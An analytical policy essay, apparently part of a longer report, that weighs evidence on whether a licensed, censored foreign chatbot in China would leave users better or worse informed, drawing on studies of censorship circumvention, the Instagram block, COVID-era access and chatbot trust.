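
When OpenAI announced its API block in June 2024, Chinese companies almost immediately tried to win over its customers. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, offered free use of their models and help with switching. Chinese developers whose apps ran on OpenAI's models could accept one of these offers, try to buy the same models through Microsoft's cloud, or keep sending requests through a server abroad and hope that OpenAI wouldn't notice.

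An app that moved to a Chinese model may have become slightly worse at English or at writing code. Its political answers may have changed less, since public apps already had reason to filter them. Developers who had been using the API privately probably lost the most, because they had been getting the original model's answers unfiltered.

Chinese models then improved quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. OpenAI's block may have helped a little by sending paying customers to Chinese firms, but those firms were already competing hard. DeepSeek had set off a price war in May 2024, a month before OpenAI's email, and Alibaba and Baidu had responded by cutting prices or giving some models away. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023. American limits on chip exports, which began earlier and affected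 the same companies, gave China another reason to want its own models.

The block applied to every developer in China on the same day, so comparisons like the ones for Google cannot separate these causes across the whole industry. A researcher could compare Chinese apps that had run on OpenAI's models with similar apps that had always used Chinese models. That would show how the block affected the apps, but not how it affected DeepSeek.

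How much practical help people lose when a foreign developer stays away depends on the gap between its models and the ones they can still use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. Several of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The estimate is more than a year old and does not measure how models answer political questions.

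If the gap in general ability is small, the replacement claim becomes more believable for chemistry homework and code, since a student who can't use ChatGPT can use something nearly as good. A small gap also weakens the practical case for offering a censored service, because a foreign developer would have little to add except better answers on restricted subjects, which its licence would limit.

### Russia in late 2026

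Russia is a more recent case, though the evidence is poor. After Anthropic's November 2026 policy drew attention to its restrictions on Russian-controlled companies, one estimate was that about 90 percent of active Claude accounts in Russia had faced some kind of restriction. A platform that gives Russian customers access to many models reported that the share of its requests going to Chinese models had risen from 15.4 to 38 percent.

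Both figures come from Russian firms with an interest in the matter. A company that sells other ways of using AI gains if customers think they are about to lose their accounts. "Restrictions" could also mean anything from a request for identification to a closed account, so we can't tell from the 90 percent figure how many people stopped using Claude.

The platform's figure is more precise but still ambiguous. If its total number of requests stayed the same, requests to Chinese models grew about two and a half times, which would mean customers found a substitute. But the share would also have reached 38 percent if requests to Chinese models had stayed flat and requests to all other models had fallen by 70 percent. That would mean many customers left the platform, perhaps for another that still offered Claude.

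If Russians did switch, they moved from an American model to models trained under another authoritarian state's rules. A journalist in Kazan who asks a Chinese model about the war in Ukraine may get a reasonable answer, because China's regulators care most about China. The model would be more likely to refuse if she asked about Tiananmen Square or for help organising a protest. A developer that considers only local companies as possible replacements would overlook those from third countries.

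### Unofficial access and the number of people who would leave it

Bao and colleagues describe a market that emerged soon after ChatGPT's release, in which sellers offered people in restricted countries accounts, phone numbers and connections that appeared to come from elsewhere. Later resellers have run services that relay customers' questions to foreign models. These customers get something close to the original model but take on risks they can't easily check. The reseller can read every question, pass off a cheaper model as the one the customer paid for, or vanish with the money. Customers who ask about forbidden subjects also have to trust a business that is vulnerable to the authorities.

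Resellers now face pressure from Anthropic's detection efforts and from China, which acted against them in 2026. Evidence from 2023 may therefore overstate how easily people in China can reach a foreign chatbot today.

This matters for *U* in the formula, the number of people who would stop taking their sensitive questions to an uncensored service if a licensed, censored one became available. Nobody has measured *U*, but the studies suggest it could be well above zero in some groups, because many people were using foreign services despite the restrictions. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which 26 percent said they regularly used virtual private networks to get round the state's blocks. The share in the whole population is presumably much lower, since Tsinghua is one of China's best universities.

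A hypothetical group of 1,000 people who take up a new censored service shows how much *U* matters. Suppose domestic chatbots answer 42 percent of sensitive questions accurately (the lower estimate for DeepSeek) and uncensored chatbots answer 90 percent accurately. The table shows how accurate the new service would have to be to avoid leaving the group worse informed overall.

| How many of the 1,000 had been using uncensored services for sensitive questions | What they do now | Accuracy the new service needs |
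|---|---|---|
| 50 | All stop | 44% |
| 260 | All stop | 54% |
| 260 | One in five stops | 45% |
| 260, whose connections fail a third of the time | All stop | 47% |

With 260 such people, as in the Tsinghua survey, the new service needs to be 12 points more accurate than domestic chatbots if all of them stop using uncensored foreign chatbots. If only one in five stops, 3 points are enough. So the size of the unofficial market matters less than what its customers do once they have a legal alternative. The studies of exits and blocks don't measure this, because they record what people do when they lose a service. Nobody has yet been able to observe whether users of uncensored chatbots in China keep them after a licensed foreign one arrives.

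Many people probably start paying for unofficial access to a foreign chatbot because they want help with everyday work. If a licensed chatbot did that work well, they might not keep the foreign one just for subjects the licensed one won't discuss. A scientist who bought an account to polish her abstracts, for example, might let it lapse, and she would then have no chatbot that would answer an occasional question about 1989.

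A developer also affects *U* by how strictly it keeps people out. If it stays out of China but does little to stop individuals there from connecting, many of them keep access to the uncensored service, and a censored version could draw them away from it. If it checks identity documents and closes relayed accounts, fewer people have that access to lose. Strict enforcement therefore makes a censored service look better, but only because the developer has already cut people off from the uncensored one.

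## What experiments and surveys show about demand for uncensored information

The formula for the engagement argument assumes that every user asks one sensitive question, but many may never ask one. If so, whether a chatbot is censored makes little political difference to them, however well it performs in an audit.

The best evidence on how much people want uncensored information predates chatbots. In 2015, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software to bypass the state's blocks, then spent 18 months tracking how they used it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reported that hardly any of the students used it to read foreign news until the researchers paid them to try.

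### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates, 1,490 from one of China's top universities and the rest from one ranked slightly lower. They didn't mention the software while recruiting, because that might have attracted students who wanted it. It turned out that 331 of the recruits already used something similar. The researchers kept surveying them for comparison and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

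| What the students received | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 185 | Comparison group |
| Encouragement only | 328 | Almost no different from the comparison group |
| Free software only | 313 | 55% activated it, and they spent almost no time on foreign news sites |
| Free software and encouragement | 650 | About 69% activated it, and they kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended |

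The software normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. It recorded which foreign sites each student visited, under an ID number instead of a name, and the students knew this.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two months, the researchers sent newsletters that introduced blocked foreign sites and explained that Chinese and foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. For the next two, they sent four short quizzes and paid students $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. The payments stopped in March 2016, and the final survey took place in April 2017.

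Among students who received only the software, 45 percent never activated it, and about a quarter of those who did hardly used it. Of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 percent activated it within a week, so the low uptake of the software wasn't because students had overlooked the offer. Fewer than 5 percent of the active users regularly read foreign news, or at most about six of the 313 students. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Encryption hid what they looked at there, so some may have come across political material, but their views of the government ended up much like those of the comparison group.

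The newsletters had no visible effect on what students read, but the quizzes did. After the payments ended, students who had received both the software and the encouragement still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on The New York Times than those with the software alone. This was a sizable difference, given that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes. The students also read much more in weeks with big censored stories, such as the April 2016 leak of the Panama Papers, records of offshore companies. When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent paid to renew it.

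At the end, these students answered 0.9 more questions correctly than the comparison group on a quiz about seven recent events that Chinese media had not covered, but they did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of recent protests in the region, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale. Of these students, 34.5 percent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21 percent of students who hadn't been reading foreign news, but they were no more likely to join protests.

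Chen and Yang checked whether students were hiding disloyal opinions. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought. The two methods gave almost the same result, with 69 and 70 percent lacking complete trust.

The students who had read uncensored foreign news learned about events the state had hidden, but some of their beliefs moved further from the truth. They became slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and they overestimated American economic growth by more than the other students did.

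### Why access alone did little

Chen and Yang's results count against several explanations for why students stayed away from the sites. Not knowing the sites existed can't have been the only reason, since students still didn't visit after the newsletters told them. Fewer than 1 percent were unaware that China censors the internet. Fear probably wasn't the main reason either, because a payment of $2.50 is unlikely to overcome a serious fear of the state. Most of those using the software had also visited pornography sites at least once, although they knew the software kept records.

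The best explanation is that students didn't expect to learn much from foreign news. Those who already had software to bypass censorship expected to learn more from foreign outlets than others did, and the students who took the quizzes raised their own estimates after reading some. People who never try a source can't find out that they have undervalued it. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang, who grew up in China, suggested that a generation raised on a blocked internet has little interest in what is outside it. People who see far more content than they could ever read may also assume they have access to everything, according to China Leadership Monitor. Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit could also explain part of the lasting change.

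The experiment's results apply mainly to people who weren't already seeking uncensored information. Chen and Yang excluded students who already used software to bypass the blocks. These students had the strongest demand and made up 22 percent of recruits at the top university and 3.4 percent at the other. Chen and Yang also cite a 2015 survey in which about 5 percent of city dwellers in China said they bypassed the blocks. No Chinese law explicitly regulated such software when the experiment began, so fear of punishment may be a stronger deterrent now.

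Nearly half the students given only the software didn't activate it, so critics of censored services can't assume that users who are denied a censored chatbot will look for an uncensored one. Defenders can't assume that a licensed chatbot with slightly better answers about 1989 would teach many people about it either, because few may ask. A familiar service that handles everyday work well could also keep people from looking further, as the domestic internet seems to have done for these students.

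Chatbots may differ from news sites in that they can give people information they weren't looking for. One of Chen and Yang's quizzes asked what share of China's underground water was polluted, and a student had to visit a foreign newspaper to find out. A student who asks an uncensored chatbot for help with a chemistry essay on groundwater might be given the same figure. An uncensored service could therefore inform people who have no interest in politics, and censoring it would remove much of that benefit. This is only a guess, but it is a good reason not to apply the results for news sites directly to chatbots.

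People who learn about censored events pass on little of what they know. When a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it.

### The Instagram block of 2014

People may also gain access to censored information while trying to keep a service they already use. On 29 September 2014, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, apparently to stop pictures of protests in Hong Kong from spreading. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) used the block to study what people do when they lose such a service. Like the studies of Google's exit, it was observational, not a randomised experiment.

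The study looked at posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, posting from there required a virtual private network or a similar tool. The number of people posting each day fell by almost half, but 53 percent kept posting. One virtual private network app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

The same software also gave users access to other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts in China rose more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within a day or so they were discussing Hong Kong's politics about as much as established users were. Views of politically sensitive Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, including pages on the 1989 crackdown, also jumped. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Instagram's users just wanted to keep using Instagram,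 unlike people in the better-known Streisand effect, who seek out information because someone has tried to suppress it.

Twitter sign-ups didn't rise when the Hong Kong protests began three days before the block, and they didn't rise in Hong Kong itself, so the protests alone are an unlikely explanation. But people who tag their location may differ from those who don't. The Wikipedia evidence is weaker because the figures don't show which country readers were in.

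These results can be reconciled with Chen and Yang's, because a small minority can visibly increase web traffic while most people with the same access ignore politics. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people bypassed the block to stay on Instagram. Blocked Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 extra views on the first day. Even if the lower estimate is right and all the extra readers were in China, that is one extra view for every 50 people who bypassed the block.

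Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a service disappears suddenly and has no good replacement, and when people run little risk of punishment for evading the block. They point out that China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely, which may have given users time to leave gradually. If a foreign chatbot disappeared from China now, the effect would probably be weaker than it was with Instagram, because good domestic chatbots are available.

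It also matters who cuts the service off. When the Chinese government blocked Instagram, the company still accepted users in China, so a virtual private network (VPN) restored their access. If a developer withdraws and closes accounts that connect through other countries, a VPN no longer restores access, and people have less reason to get one.

Critics of censored services can cite the gateway effect too. Someone who needs a virtual private network to reach a foreign chatbot for work can also use it to open Wikipedia or a foreign newspaper. A licensed version of the chatbot removes that work-related reason to get a private network. Counting the chatbot's accurate answers would not capture this loss, but it could matter to the minority who would have used the network to find other uncensored information.

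### The COVID-19 lockdown

In January 2020, demand rose because people urgently wanted news. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), another observational study, examined what happened after the authorities locked down Wuhan, where the pandemic began. According to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, the number of people using Twitter from China rose to 1.4 times its previous level and later settled about 10 percent above it. About 320,000 people joined because of the crisis. Lantern also reported that Twitter activity in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, doubled and was still at that level 30 days later.

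People who came to Chinese-language Wikipedia for news of the virus also read about other subjects. Lantern reports that views of politically sensitive pages stayed high through May 2020, even for subjects unrelated to the pandemic. It also found that people in Germany, Italy, Iran and Russia used Wikipedia more during their own outbreaks but showed no special interest in sensitive subjects. This makes it less likely that people in China read those pages simply because they were bored at home.

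A calm year may therefore be a poor guide to how much a chatbot's omissions matter. In an epidemic, many people suddenly have questions the state doesn't want answered. If a licensed chatbot has already been meeting their everyday needs, fewer of them will have another source ready.

Twitter also let people read without revealing much about themselves. UCLA Luskin, the public affairs school of one of the researchers, reports that some users who posted only harmless messages still followed foreign news media or pro-democracy activists. A chatbot user, however, has to type the question, and where rules require companies to report some users, people may be more reluctant to ask a licensed chatbot about politics than to quietly follow an activist.

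### Whether users notice censorship, and whether telling them helps

OpenAI has promised to tell users when the law has made it leave something out, which will help them most if they then look for the information elsewhere. No published experiment seems to have tested whether users of a censored chatbot do so after being told, or measured how often they notice a refusal or a slanted answer. Pan and Xu said their findings had implications for users' "very awareness of being censored", according to Euronews (2026), but they tested models rather than people.

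Chen and Yang told students in newsletters that Chinese outlets reported sensitive events differently from foreign ones, but the students didn't seek out the foreign coverage. That is a discouraging precedent for chatbot notices that a subject is censored, though such a notice would reach someone who had just asked about the subject and so already had a reason to look elsewhere.

Recent experiments show that warnings can make ordinary chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), based on a survey in December 2025 and January 2026 of Americans about common economic misconceptions, reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people had read that it might reflect progressive or conservative ideas. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning beforehand helped people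 resist a chatbot's attempts to change their minds.

A warning about slant might therefore protect users of a censored chatbot from some of its false accounts, but it could also make them doubt its accurate answers. Such a chatbot may be right about medicine and wrong about history, and a general warning doesn't help users tell which answers are accurate. A notice attached to a particular answer might do better, but neither experiment tested one, and neither shows whether people went on to consult another source.

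People may trust chatbots too readily without a warning. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that users see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuasion than human sources, which makes users more open to views they don't hold. That trust might lead users to believe a slanted account of 1989, but it might also lead them to believe an honest one that contradicted what they had learned at school.

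### Whether a firm's compliance changes how people see censorship

A survey experiment could test one version of the legitimation charge, the claim that a respected firm's compliance leads citizens to accept censorship, but it is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

In early 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one (*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, 2026). DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was greater among people with more trust in the country's institutions, who felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek and rated its competence and reliability more favourably.

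This suggests that people's opinions of the state may affect their opinions of a chatbot. The charge of legitimation depends on the reverse, that opinions of a company affect opinions of the state's rules. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, and a large share of the sample were young students. If people do judge products by their view of the state that approves them, a licence might raise trust in a foreign chatbot among the state's supporters and lower it among critics. The critics would then be the hardest to persuade that a famous company's participation made the rules respectable.

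The survey also gives some evidence on whether people would give up uncensored services for a licensed one. The researchers included only people who had used both Chinese and foreign products within three months, so the survey shows that some people keep both, but not how common this is.

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that censorship hasn't put off users abroad, although DeepSeek has declined to answer even a question as simple as who Xi Jinping is. Widespread use doesn't show that people approve of the censorship. A programmer in Nairobi may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and writes good code, and never ask it about Xi. Still, if customers don't punish Chinese companies for censoring, an American developer considering a licence in China may expect to lose few customers elsewhere.
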